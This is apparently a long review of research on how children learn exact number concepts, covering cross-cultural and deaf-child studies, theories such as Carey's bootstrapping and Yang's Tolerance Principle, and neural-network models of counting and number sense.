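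Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as having the concept. If it is enough to know that every set has one exact number, which changes only when something is added or removed, the homesigners had the concept without a count list. But an integer concept also requires representing seven as distinct from eight, and they mostly did not show that they could do this. The evidence is consistent with the view that people can understand that quantities are exact without number words, but need a stable set of symbols to represent a particular large number and keep it in mind. Number words are the most common such symbols, and perhaps the easiest to learn.

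### Late access to language

Researchers can separate the effects of language exposure from those of age by studying deaf and hard-of-hearing children. Most have hearing parents who don't sign, so they get little language until they receive hearing aids or cochlear implants, or enter a signing school. These children show delays with number. Deaf children with signing parents get a full language from birth and do not show the same delays, so deafness itself is not the cause.

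*Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* (Santos, Brownell and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 deaf and hard-of-hearing children who used spoken English with 44 hearing children, all aged about three to seven. On the Give-N task, scored from 0 to 6, the deaf and hard-of-hearing children averaged 4.0 and the hearing children 5.2. The researchers then replaced each child's age with "hearing age", the time since the child first had access to speech. For example, a four-year-old who got hearing aids at one has a hearing age of three. The difference between the groups was then no longer significant, although a Bayesian analysis gave only weak evidence that no gap remained.

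The deaf children did pay attention to number. Children in both groups saw a picture of squares, then chose between a picture with the same number of squares and one with the same total area. Those who understood the game chose number about three-quarters of the time. Parent-reported vocabulary did not account for the gap in number knowledge, but an earlier study by Shusterman and colleagues, which tested vocabulary directly, found that it accounted for the whole gap. Hearing age also combines everything that comes with access to speech, including talk about number, which Santos and colleagues did not measure.

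More surprisingly, children who were exposed to language late did worse with sets of two and three, which parallel individuation should handle without any language. Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, tested 153 children aged three to seven, 96 of them deaf or hard of hearing. An experimenter dropped two or three balls into a wooden elephant's head, two rolled out of the trunk, and the child had to say whether a ball was still stuck inside. The odds of getting both trials right were about 2.6 times higher for children exposed to language from birth than for those exposed later. Whether the language was English or American Sign Language made no difference.

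Quam and colleagues had predicted no effect of timing, and there are reasons to be cautious about the one they found. The children with early language came from better-off families on average, although the effect remained after a statistical adjustment for this. Children also had to understand instructions and answer in language. With only two trials of two choices each, a child who guessed would pass a quarter of the time. A late start with language may weaken memory or attention without affecting object tracking itself.

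### A grammatical form for two

Grammar can also help children learn number. Standard Slovenian has a dual, a form used for exactly two things: one button is *gumb*, two are *gumba* and three or more are *gumbe*. Some regional dialects have largely lost it. *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning?* (Marušič, Žaucer and colleagues, 2016) used this difference to compare children who share a country, a school system and most of a language. The main analyses covered 265 children aged two to four in four towns.

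In the two towns with the dual, 41% of the children were two-knowers, compared with 22.9% in the two without it. Slightly more children in the dual towns also knew at least "two" (76% against 71%), a difference that was significant once the researchers adjusted for age and counting. This suggests that the larger share of two-knowers isn't only due to children getting stuck at "two". But a smaller share of children in the dual towns knew "three" or more (31% and 38%, compared with 41% and 54% in the others).

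Much of the effect came from Ljubljana, the capital and the richest of the four towns. Children in Slovenska Bistrica, the other dual town, did not differ reliably from children in the towns without the dual. Income can't explain the whole pattern, since Nova Gorica, which lacks the dual, is richer than Slovenska Bistrica but had fewer two-knowers. Children who knew "two" also understood the dual better. When asked for *gumba* with no number word, two-knowers in Ljubljana gave exactly two buttons 61% of the time, compared with 22% for children who didn't yet know "two". In the towns without the dual, children mostly learned the dual form after learning "three".

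These children had little help from counting. The Slovenian groups could count to between six and eight on average, compared with about 18 for children in San Diego. Children therefore seem to learn something about a number word's meaning from the sentences around it that they do not learn from the count list.

### People who have the list but not the numbers

In these studies, being able to recite the count list did not guarantee an understanding of exact number. In Quam and colleagues' data, knowing the cardinal principle predicted children's success on the elephant task, but how high they could count did not. One child who learned American Sign Language late could count to 20 but could not reliably give more than three toy fish. Some Tsimane' adults who could count fully still had a poor grasp of basic counting principles, and people sometimes switched to approximation for quantities they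 still had number words for.

Everyone in these studies could also see or touch objects, keep track of at least a few of them, and watch someone add or remove one. A list of symbols matters a great deal to people who can already do all this. A model trained only on text has the list, along with the grammar and sums that surround number words in sentences, but no objects to attach the words to. No group of people learns number that way, so these natural experiments can't show whether text alone would be enough.

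## Theories of how a new concept can be learned

A subset-knower has a memorised list of words and the two number systems found in infants, but none of these can represent exactly seven. A theory of number learning has to explain how children acquire a representation that can. Much of the debate concerns Susan Carey's answer, which she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

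### Bootstrapping step by step

Two-year-olds learn to say "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey argues that at first these words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d" would. She calls such a list a placeholder structure, because its symbols have a fixed order before they have meanings.

Over the next year or more, the child learns the meanings of the first three or four number words separately. Mathieu Le Corre and Carey proposed in 2007 that the child stores a model of a single thing, {i}, in long-term memory and applies "one" to any set that pairs off exactly with it. "Two" gets a model with two members, {j, k}, and so on. The child does this using parallel individuation and an ability to compare small sets by pairing. The child can also use grammar to learn that number words describe quantity and don't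 name particular sets, because they appear in the same places in sentences as "some" and "all".

A child who knows "three" can then notice that when she counts three crackers, she ends on "three", the same word she would use for them without counting. The same is true of one cracker and of two. Carey argues that this prompts the child to line up the count list with the sets. Moving from "two" to "three" on the list goes with adding one member to the set {j, k}. The child extends the match to the rest of the list, so that "six", which comes after "five", must apply to sets with one more thing than sets of five.

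In Carey's formulation, the child learns that if counting a set ends on one word, counting it again after adding one thing will end on the next word. This rule covers only the words the child can recite, perhaps the first ten, so it falls short of a full concept of the integers. In her early writings, Carey described this step as producing the first representations of integers, but she now says that children need several more episodes of bootstrapping to get a general concept. Some children may not learn even this limited rule when they start counting, since many new counters fail the unit task, which tests it.

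A parrot provides some evidence that a learner can work out an exact quantity from a symbol's place in an order. Irene Pepperberg had taught Alex, an African grey, to use "one" to "six" for sets of objects, though not in that order and never as a list to recite. She then taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8, without showing him what quantities they stood for. This training left open whether 7 meant seven, nine or twenty. But the first time Alex had to say how many treats were in a set of seven, he gave the name for 7. When he had to pick out a set of seven or eight from three sets, he was right on 11 of 12 trials. Carey takes this as bootstrapping in an animal that could not count. But Alex was one bird, and the numbers in his decades of training had all been spaced one apart.

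### Innate principles

Gelman and Gallistel hold that children have the principles of counting from the start and only have to learn the words. Spelke describes some of the evidence. Young children will start counting from a different item when asked, and they object when someone skips an item or counts one twice. Some say number words in a consistent order of their own before they know the standard list, which is hard to explain as imitation.

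This theory can also explain why children learn number words so slowly. Suppose a child already has the concept of exactly seven but can't yet count. When she hears "seven" used for seven blocks, she may perceive six one time and eight another, because she has only her approximate sense of number to go on. She will need many examples to work out which of her concepts the word names. The Give-N task therefore can't refute the theory, and a fair test has to avoid number words.

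Véronique Izard, Arlette Streri and Spelke designed an experiment for children just under three. Each child saw five or six finger puppets on a tree with six branches, one puppet to a branch. The puppets then went into a box, and the child had to put them back on the tree. When there were six puppets, the researchers secretly removed one, so that the child could never find more than five. Children who had started with six puppets searched longer for another than children who had started with five. Evidently they could use the branches to keep track of an exact set.

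In another version, one puppet left the box and came back, and the children still succeeded. But when an identical-looking puppet replaced the one that left, they searched for equally long whether there had been five puppets or six. They seemed to be tracking the particular puppets, not their number. A child with an innate grasp of exact number should have known that taking one away and adding another leaves the number unchanged. The two versions were about equally long and complex, so the children are unlikely to have failed because the events were hard to follow.

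Spelke concludes that exact number is not innate. Gelman, Gallistel and Alan Leslie have also revised the original theory, adding an innate concept of exactly one to the approximate number system. Carey writes in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011) that Gelman, in her later work, accepts that the approximate system alone does not represent exactly one.

### Other routes through language

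Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, also doubted that children learn number by mapping a list of mostly empty symbols onto the world. In Spelke's account, they learn it through ordinary grammar, without needing to count. They first learn noun phrases that name kinds of thing, such as "a cup". They then join such phrases, as in "the dog and the cat", and learn that "two pets" can describe the same animals. Next they connect these phrases to the approximate number system, which represents "three dogs" as more than "two dogs". Finally they combine number phrases. "Three cows and two horses" specifies an exact number of animals, even for a child who has no word for that number, and "two groups of three puppets" does the same by multiplication.

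Several findings fit this account. The number of nouns a child knows predicts her number-word knowledge better than her age does. Preschoolers can say how many bricks are in a box after someone adds two to the two already there, well before they can say what two and two make. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues asked Tsimane' children whether two piles of eight cookies stayed equal after changes to one of them. Some children who could count out sets failed, and some who couldn't count out sets succeeded.

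Spelke also questions whether children who have memorised the count list can use its order. Adults with brain injuries that impair their approximate sense of number can often still recite the list, but when asked whether six is bigger than five, many start counting from "one". Carey replies that evidence from adults and five-year-olds doesn't show how two-year-olds learn. She also asks why people with a full language but no count list, such as the Pirahã, have not built exact numbers out of noun phrases. This is a serious problem for Spelke's theory, though the Pirahã also seem to lack the exact words for two and three that the process would combine.

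David Barner and his colleagues give more weight to the counting procedure. They propose that children first master counting as a routine for handing over the right number of things, and infer its logic later, with practice. Yang (2016) reports in *The Linguistic Origin of the Next Number* that Davidson, Eng and Barner found children who could count past 30 but failed the unit task with numbers below 10. Barner's account explains the long delay between counting and understanding better than a single moment of insight does, but it doesn't explain how a child gets from a routine to a rule about all numbers.

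The linguist Charles Yang proposes that the rule comes from the number words themselves. English-speaking children have to discover that "forty-six" follows "forty-five" by a general pattern, although "eleven" and "twelve" follow none. They solve a similar problem when they learn to add "-ed" to verbs despite exceptions such as "went". Yang's Tolerance Principle states when they can do it. A rule that could apply to N items becomes productive, meaning that the child will extend it to new items, only if the number of exceptions e is small enough:

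e ≤ N / ln N.

Yang derives this limit on exceptions by assuming that children choose whichever takes less time, using a rule with a list of exceptions or searching a single list of every item. In one experiment, children aged five to seven learned plurals for nine invented nouns, for which the formula allows 9 / ln 9, or about 4.1, exceptions. Nearly all the children used the regular ending for new nouns when four of the nine were irregular, but almost none did when six were.

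English has 17 number words below 100 that children must learn by rote: "one" to "thirteen", "fifteen", "twenty", "thirty" and "fifty". The smallest N for which N / ln N reaches 17 is 73, so a child who can count to 73 should be able to keep counting indefinitely. Mandarin, in which eleven is "ten-one", has at most 12 such words and a threshold of 46.

Pierina Cheung and colleagues' data roughly fit these thresholds. Of 67 children learning English, 57 could not count past 70, and most of the others got beyond 90. Of 126 children learning Mandarin, 47 could not count past 50, 60 reached 100, and only 19 stopped in between. Children who could count to at least 80 were nearly perfect on the unit task, even with numbers in the seventies. Only half of those who stopped between 20 and 79 were consistently right within the range they could count.

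Yang assumes that children are born knowing one and two, and knowing that two is one plus one. In his theory, once they have a rule for forming the next number word, they extend the relation between one and two to every pair of consecutive numbers. The evidence for the word rule is better than the evidence for this inference. Children who count to 80 have also had more practice with numbers, which could explain their success on the unit task. And forming the next number word, as in the "mobi" experiment, doesn't require knowing any quantities.

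### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. Carey sets out his argument in a form due to another philosopher, Georges Rey:

- All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
- A learner can form a hypothesis only by combining concepts she already has, using logic.
- Concepts named by single words, such as "dog", mostly can't be broken down into other concepts.

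Fodor argued that to learn what "dog" means, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it means *dog*, which requires already having the concept. He concluded that almost all such concepts are innate, including *carburettor*. Applied to number, the argument is that a child can't confirm that "seven" refers to sets of exactly seven unless she can already represent exactly seven.

Carey rejects the first two premises, partly on the evidence of birds. Indigo buntings migrate at night and steer by the stars, but they have to learn which stars mark north. As nestlings, they register the point around which the night sky turns. When researchers made a planetarium's sky turn around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. A nestling's brain computes which stars mark north from what it sees, without testing a list of candidates, and the bird can then represent something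 it couldn't before.

Carey thinks that parts of number learning also involve no hypotheses. A child memorising "five, six, seven" is no more testing a hypothesis than someone memorising a telephone number. When the child later matches the list to small sets, "seven" gets its meaning partly from its place in the list and its use in counting. On this account, the child never has to define seven in terms she had as an infant.

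Rey objects that a child who can end up with a concept must have had it all along, and that learning only makes it available for use. Carey answers that in this sense everybody has every concept they could learn, which is true but explains nothing. She cares instead about which concepts an infant can already think with.

The buntings show that Fodor's account of learning is not true in general. But natural selection has prepared them to use what they learn, and children have no such preparation for the number seven. Unlike dogs, numbers can be defined from simpler ideas, such as one and the successor function, or pairing off and enough logic. If infants have those ideas, they could in principle build the integers by combining them. Carey concedes that psychologists know very little about the logic available to infants. If it turned out to be rich enough, she would withdraw her claim that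 bootstrapping increases what children can express, but not her account of how they learn. Fodor's objection, as applied to number, therefore depends partly on facts about infants that nobody has established.

### Numbers that start again

The psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield raised a different problem, which *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) describes in detail. What a child learns from "one", "two" and "three" fits the ordinary number system, in which "eleven" means one more than ten, but it also fits a cyclic system in which the quantities start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. Rips and colleagues argued that if children never choose the cyclic system, they must already have something equivalent to the natural numbers guiding them, so bootstrapping presupposes what it was supposed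 to explain.

Children learn cyclic systems, such as the days of the week. One child told an interviewer that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but insisted there wasn't.

Carey replies that, to notice the pattern, a child only needs to see that a set of three has one more member than a set of two. Parallel individuation lets the child do this without any general rule about successors. The child's first generalisation also covers only a short list of words, not an infinite series.

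Carey regards why the child generalises in one way and not another as a problem for every theory of learning. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that all the emeralds anyone has examined are green, but they are also "grue", a made-up colour that means green until some future date and blue afterwards. The evidence alone doesn't explain why people expect the next emerald to be green. For number, Carey answers that the structures the child lines up limit what the child will consider. The words on the child's list are all different, and the sets keep growing, so nothing suggests a return to the start. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a learner who could consider cyclic systems would reject them.

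### Learning as a search for a program

Piantadosi and colleagues built a computer model that can consider them. It represents the meaning of the number words as a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. The programs consist of basic operations that, the researchers assume, children have by the time they learn number words:

- checking whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
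- taking a member out of a set, and a few other operations on sets
- logical operations such as "if" and "not"
- finding the next or previous word on the count list
- recursion, which lets a program call itself.

A two-knower's program returns "one" for a set of one and "two" for a set of two, and is undefined for anything else. The cardinal-principle knower's program is recursive:

word(S) = "one" if S has one member; otherwise, next(word(S with one member removed)).

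Given three ducks, the program removes one and finds the word for the remaining two. To do that, it removes another and finds the word for the one that is left, which is "one". The next word, "two", is the word for two ducks, and the word after that, "three", is the word for all three.

The model hears words paired with sets, in proportions taken from recordings of adults talking to young children, and weighs each program by Bayes' rule:

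P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program).

The last factor favours short programs. It also includes a penalty γ on any program that uses recursion, because recursion requires a lot of memory. In the main simulation ln γ = −25, so a recursive program starts out about 70 billion times less likely than an equally simple one without recursion.

The other factor measures how well a program predicts the words. With a list of ten words and the researchers' usual settings, the correct word for a set has a probability of 0.775 if the program answers correctly, 0.025 if it answers wrongly, and 0.1, the same as every other word, if its answer is undefined. Leaving "five" undefined therefore scores better than guessing.

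This produces the stages seen in children. "One" is by far the most frequent number word, so the model first adopts a program for "one", and then adds "two" and "three". Each example of "five" paired with a set of five raises the odds of the recursive program over the three-knower's by a factor of 0.775 / 0.1, or 7.75. About a dozen such examples outweigh the penalty, if the programs are otherwise equally simple. The model then switches to the recursive program, which gives all the words on the list their meanings at once.

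A cyclic program that starts again after five needs an extra instruction, so it is longer and less likely from the start. It also mislabels larger sets, so each example of a set of six labelled "six" makes it 31 times less likely relative to the ordinary program. But when the researchers labelled sets of six "one" and sets of seven "two", the model learned the cyclic system. A learner can thus reject cyclic numbers without being built to do so.

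The researchers did not give the model a basic operation for cycles, and they accept that its predictions would change if young children turned out to have one. The model is also given the count list, so it doesn't explain how a child learns that the list itself never loops back. It doesn't predict when the switch should come either. Without the extra penalty on recursion, it switches soon after learning "one", which children don't do. With a very large penalty, it stays at "four" for a long time.

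The model also does not answer Fodor's objection. Every program it could learn is a combination of operations it had from the start. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this and argue that new concepts come from new combinations. For this reason Carey denies that what the model does is bootstrapping. Knowing "one", "two" and "three" plays no part in how it finds the recursive program. She also doubts that children consider anywhere near the roughly 11,000 programs the researchers compared, or that they have all the logic the model uses. Alex is a further problem, because he had never heard the words for seven and eight with sets of those sizes, and the model learns only from such pairs.

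### Learning as the invention of a type

In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, a 2026 draft, Das, Cheyette and colleagues try to answer these criticisms. Their model represents a child's knowledge as a small programming language with several types. A type is a kind of data along with the operations that apply to it. For example, dates are a type, and one can add a day to a date but not take its square root.

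In this model, the child starts with one type for the approximate number system and another for parallel individuation, which contains x, xx, xxx and xxxx. The number words form an incomplete third type. It has an operation for finding the next word, but the words have no meanings at first, and later their only meanings come from the small sets.

A two-knower can see only one match between "next word" and "one more", from "one" to "two". A three-knower can see two, which begins to look like a pattern. The model can then save memory by storing the meaning of "one" and a single rule instead of three separate meanings. The rule can't keep relying on pictures of small sets, because these only go up to four. The model therefore makes the number words a separate type, in which "five" means one more than "four" and needs no picture of five things.

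The model scores each candidate language L on a range of number tasks T by its utility:

U = γ₁(t)A − γ₂Cₘ − γ₃C_c − γ₄

- U is the utility of L for those tasks.
- A is how accurately L solves them.
- Cₘ is the cost of remembering L, which is lower when L is short and when its parts share a pattern.
- C_c is the cost of computing with L, measured by how many steps it takes to solve the tasks.
- γ₁(t) is the weight on accuracy. It grows with time t, so an older child will accept a more costly language if it gives better answers.
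- γ₂ and γ₃ are the weights on the two costs.
- γ₄ is a constant, which lowers every candidate's score by the same amount.

The amount of computation involved helps to explain why children still have much to learn after they can count out a set. Following a suggestion by Davidson, Eng and Barner, the model represents a learner who has just started counting as deciding whether nine is more than six by counting up to each from "one". This takes so many steps that children may give up and guess. Later the model stores shortcuts, such as the fact that words further along the counting list stand for larger numbers.

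A language must also occur to the child before she can adopt it. If her current language is L₀, the probability that she comes up with L is

P(L | L₀) ∝ exp(−αC_d),

where C_d is the cost of discovering L from L₀, and α is a constant that sets how strongly this cost matters. The cost falls as the child spends time with what she already knows, and falls faster with practice on certain tasks.

The two models make different predictions about a three-knower who gets extra practice counting sets of one, two and three. In the 2012 model, her present program and the recursive one both give the right word for each of these sets with a probability of 0.775. The extra examples favour neither program, so they can't speed up the switch, though larger numbers can. In Das and colleagues' model, the same practice draws attention to the match between "next word" and "one more", which lowers the discovery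 cost and makes the last step happen sooner.

Piantadosi and colleagues had suggested testing their theory against analogy by changing what three-knowers hear. Das and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Dominic Gibson, Elizabeth Gunderson and Susan Levine on parents' number talk, in which extra counting with small numbers sped up children's grasp of the cardinal principle. This favours analogy, but Das and colleagues knew of the result and designed the discovery cost to account for it. Also, the 2012 model describes an ideal learner who always finds the best program for the data, so adding a realistic, slow search might let practice with small numbers help in that model too.

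It is also doubtful that the newer model answers Fodor. Das and colleagues argue that children have a general ability to invent types, which is hard to use until something like a count list suggests how. If so, nothing specific to large numbers is innate. But a follower of Fodor could reply that a mind able to define recursive types could express the integers all along. Moreover, the computer in the simulation chooses from 75 languages that the researchers specified in advance, including the one with the new type.

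### A learner that only reads

These theories imply quite different things about a system that reads a vast amount of text and never perceives an object, though nobody devised them for such a system.

On Carey's theory, a network trained only on text would have an excellent placeholder structure but no small sets to match it to. It should put number words in order without knowing how many things they stand for, unless something in the text can replace the sets. Descriptions of adding and removing things, such as "she had three eggs and bought one more", might be enough. Carey allows that people can bootstrap from one abstract structure to another, as James Clerk Maxwell did when he used the mathematics of forces in a fluid to model electromagnetism, but Maxwell already understood fluids.

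Gelman and Gallistel's theory gives the least reason to expect a neural network to learn exact number, because a network that starts with random weights has no counting principles for number words to express. If such a network learned exact number anyway, that would show that some learners don't need innate principles, though children might still have them.

Text contains many of the noun phrases that Spelke's theory requires, so a network trained on enough text should learn that three cows and two horses make five animals. But it would lack the perceptual systems that give "two" and "three" their first meanings, so it should learn how numbers combine better than it learns how many things each number word refers to.

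If Barner is right about procedures, a system should learn more about number by counting than by reading more sentences with numbers in them. Text contains things to count, such as the letters in a word or the items on a shopping list. A system that went through a list and gave each item the next number word would be counting in the strict sense.

Yang's theory predicts that the system should soon be able to form the next number word after any number, even one it has never seen, because it would be exposed to far more than the 73 number words the theory requires. It would still need another source for the meanings of "one" and "two", which Yang assumes children are born with.

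The 2012 model can't learn from bare text, because every example has to pair a word with a set. If written descriptions could replace sets, a huge amount of data would quickly outweigh the penalty on recursion, and the system should pass through the subset-knower stages almost at once. Under Das and colleagues' model, the system would also need an operation that already means "one more" before it could match "next word" to it, and extra text would help only if it supplied that operation.

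## Small networks trained on children's tasks

Theories of number learning differ on what a learner starts with. Researchers can't change what a child is born with, but they can choose a small neural network's starting weights, decide what it practises and examine it at any point. Some have studied whether vision networks acquire something like the approximate number system just from processing pictures. Others have trained networks to count, often on a version of the Give-N task, and compared their progress with children's.

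### Number in networks that nobody taught to count

In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network only to reconstruct pictures of scattered objects, without giving it the number of objects in each picture. According to the review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, they used 51,200 pictures with up to 32 objects each. After training, the activity of some units (the individual elements in a network's layers) rose or fell steadily with the number of objects and barely depended on how much area the objects covered.

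Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, explain the network's sensitivity to number as a by-product of learning to reconstruct pictures. Number was one of the hidden factors behind the variation in the pictures, so a network that captured it could reconstruct them better. One layer marked small spots of contrast, and the next added up the marks and corrected for total area. When the researchers used the number-sensitive units to compare two sets, accuracy followed Weber's law and was about as good as an adult's.

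Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported in 2019 on a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. Some of its units responded most strongly to one number of items and less to neighbouring numbers, as some neurons in monkeys do. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* recounts that other researchers then found such units in untrained networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) took AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and randomly shuffled the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer, which destroyed what it had learned. Some units were still tuned to number when tested with patterns of 1 to 30 dots. One likely reason is that the summed output of many small filters tends to grow with the number of dots, even if the weights are random.

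Zorzi and Testolin measured how much experience improves a network's ability to compare the sizes of sets. Their network had a layer of fixed filters resembling cells in the retina, followed by a layer with random weights. They tested it by training a separate output layer to pick the larger of two sets. Its Weber fraction, which measures how big a relative difference has to be before a learner can detect it, was about 0.35 before the network had processed any pictures of sets. After it had processed them, the fraction fell to 0.20, about the level of illiterate adults, and the number-sensitive units increased from 23 to 62. Children also improve, from telling sets apart at a ratio of one to three as newborns to one to two at six months and two to three at ten months.

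The untrained network relied partly on area. When one set had twice as many items as the other, the network was right 99% of the time if the set with more items also had bigger items and covered more area, but only 65% of the time if that set had smaller items and covered less area. After experience with pictures, it was right 97% and 96% of the time, respectively. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, which compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one, also found that the coding of number in realistic scenes depended on experience. Zorzi and Testolin's untrained network also needed feedback to make its comparisons. Feedback on as few as 184 pairs of images was enough for the easier ratios, but newborns in experiments get no feedback.

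Evolution could also produce a sense of quantity. Zorzi and Testolin describe a simulation by Hope and colleagues in which 200 agents, each controlled by a small network, searched a grid for food. The agents learned nothing during their lives, but those that collected more food were more likely to pass on their weights. After several million rounds, many could reliably choose the larger of two amounts, and they did better when the amounts were further apart. About a fifth still chose at random, presumably because they had collected enough food by being fast. The task was easier than real vision because the agents received each quantity as a number of active inputs and didn't have to separate number from size.

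An approximate sense of number therefore doesn't require inborn knowledge of number, although infants may still have some. This approximate sense also isn't a concept of integers, because a unit that responds most to seven dots also responds to six and eight.

### A vision network compared with people of different ages

*Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2026) follows a network through its training, whereas most research of this kind compares a finished network with adults. Wang and Varma trained ResNet-50, a standard vision network with about 25.6 million weights, to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it for 90 epochs, or passes through the photographs, and saved a copy after each one.

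They gave each copy pictures of one to nine items and measured how similar its vectors were for each pair of numbers. They assumed that the more similar two vectors were, the longer a person would take to tell the corresponding numbers apart. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart (the distance effect) and when the numbers are small (the size effect). Both effects occur because comparison depends on the ratio of the two numbers. Comparisons become more precise as children grow.

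These effects were absent at the start of training. The distance and ratio effects appeared early and then grew stronger, while the size effect was weaker throughout. When Wang and Varma reduced the vectors for one group of pictures to positions on a line, the numbers came to resemble a human number line. The pattern was clearest for simple shapes. With clip art from the web, a power function, the curve that often describes human learning, explained only 12% of the change in the distance effect across training and 1% in the ratio effect. With the four simplest groups of pictures, it explained between 35% and 49%. Wang and Varma compared these results with the general pattern in people, not with measurements from particular children.

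For geometry, Wang and Varma did have human data, from 400 people aged 6 to 51 whom Véronique Izard and Elizabeth Spelke had tested. Each of the 43 problems, which fell into seven classes, showed six images. Five shared a property, such as having parallel lines, and the task was to find the odd one out. Wang and Varma treated two epochs of training as one year of a person's life and correlated the model and human learning curves.

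| Class of problem | Example | Did the network improve? | Correlation with people's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometrical figures | Circle, square | Yes | 0.54 |
| Euclidean geometry | Parallel lines | Yes | 0.50 |
| Metric properties | Middle of a segment | Yes | 0.23 |
| Topology | Inside and outside | Yes | −0.05 |
| Chiral figures | A shape and its mirror image | Hardly | −0.01 |
| Symmetrical figures | Symmetry about a vertical axis | Hardly | −0.03 |
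| Geometrical transformations | Rotation | Hardly | −0.19 |

Wang and Varma count the first four classes as matching human development, but the correlation is statistically reliable only for figures and Euclidean geometry. Even these correlations are modest evidence, because any two learners that improve with practice will have somewhat similar curves. People were also far more accurate than the network overall.

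Wang and Varma suggest that people may have inborn knowledge of the three classes the network failed to learn, or may need to be taught them. Inborn knowledge is an unlikely explanation for transformations, since children aged three to six in an earlier study showed no sensitivity to any of the eight transformation problems. The network may have failed with mirror images simply because the training program flipped half the photographs from left to right at random and kept their labels, which encouraged the network to treat an image and its mirror image as the same. Training details like this, which have no counterpart in childhood, can cause a network to succeed as well as fail.

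### Give-N as a game with rewards

A network can have a sense of quantity without being able to count. *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (Dulberg, Webb and Cohen, 2021) turns Give-N into a reinforcement learning problem, in which a network tries actions and gets rewards or penalties but no demonstrations.

The objects lay in a row of 40 places, each containing 1 for an object or 0 for nothing. There are 2⁴⁰ possible rows, or about a trillion, which is too many to memorise. The network received a request for N objects and then selected places one at a time. Each object it took disappeared from the row. Instead of taking another, it could choose "done". It received:

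- 0 for taking an object
- −1 for selecting an empty place
- +5 for stopping after exactly N objects
- −|N − n| for stopping after some other number, n.

A network that gave six objects when asked for four would lose two points. Every row contained at least ten more objects than requested, so taking all of them was never correct.

Children can recite number words before they can do Give-N, so the researchers first trained a separate counting module on the numbers 1 to 15 and then froze its weights. One part of the module, e, turned a number into an embedding. Another, s, turned that embedding into the embedding of the next number, and a third, d, turned embeddings back into numbers:

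d(e(n)) = n and d(s(e(n))) = n + 1.

During Give-N, the module first supplied the embedding of the requested number, then those for one, two, three and so on, one per step. Since the module did the reciting, the network had to learn how to use the recited numbers to determine when to stop.

Dulberg and colleagues compared four designs, training each 30 times from different random weights. The main design had an external memory. If the request is for three, the network stores the embedding of "three" in memory with a marker, a vector the network produces. At each later step, the memory compares the current count with the stored embeddings and returns the markers of those that match best. When the count reaches "three", the memory returns the marker stored with the request, and the network can learn to stop when it receives that marker. The same rule works for twelve, as long as the marker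 means "the number to stop at" and not "three".

A simplified design had no memory and received only a score for how similar the current count was to the request. The other two, an LSTM and a single-layer transformer, received the embeddings directly. An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. The single-layer transformer was a very small version of the design behind large language models.

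All the networks trained first on selecting objects for 50,000 rounds, then on Give-N for 450,000 rounds, starting with requests for one object. The program added the next number whenever a network was right at least 66% of the time on the largest number so far, a threshold close to the usual criterion for children.

| Design | Runs that reached the criterion for every number from 1 to 10 | Learned faster after the first few numbers | Could give 11 to 15 |
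|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | 30 of 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity score only | 30 of 30 | No | Yes |
| LSTM | 25 of 30 | No | No |
| Transformer | 3 of 30 | No | No |

The network with memory learned the first numbers slowly and the later ones quickly, sometimes almost at once. Its progress best fit an S-shaped curve with an average turning point of 4.38. Children stop learning numbers one at a time close to that point, although the network's change was more gradual. Dulberg and colleagues point out that Wynn tested children at intervals of at least five weeks, so a gradual change in a child could look sudden.

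The network could give 11 to 15 objects without having practised those requests, though the counting module had already learned embeddings for those numbers. This is still an achievement, like that of a child who has worked out how to use counting and can apply it to the rest of the numbers she can recite. But the network could not go beyond 15, the last number on its list.

The design with only a similarity score did even better at 11 to 15, but its learning never sped up. A learner can therefore acquire a general counting procedure without the speed-up that psychologists associate with it. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the speed-up reflects the difficulty of learning to use the memory. They also warn that their network may have learned a systematic but narrow procedure rather than a general understanding of number, and that the same could be true of some children.

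### Networks that learned by imitation

Earlier counting networks had learned from demonstrations, and their progress looked less like children's. Dulberg and colleagues describe a recurrent network by Fang and colleagues (2018) that learned the numbers in the right order, but its learning did not speed up. Another network, by Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad (2020), learned four counting tasks on a small grid, but it mastered giving larger numbers of objects before it mastered giving one. Neither group tested its network on numbers larger than those in training.

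Hein and Diepold (2024), in *Exploring Early Number Abilities With Multimodal Transformers*, trained a much larger transformer on a more varied set of 35 tasks. It learned from videos in which a program moved a hand among objects and digits, with instructions in words. It saw 10,000 training examples for each task, in random order. The tasks came from a 1973 curriculum for young children, and psychologists had tested children on many of them to find out which tasks they mastered first.

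By the end of training, the model gave the right number of objects, from one to ten, 95% of the time. The failure of Dulberg and colleagues' transformer, which had a single layer and learned from rewards, is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general. The transformer that succeeded had 32 layers and learned by imitation.

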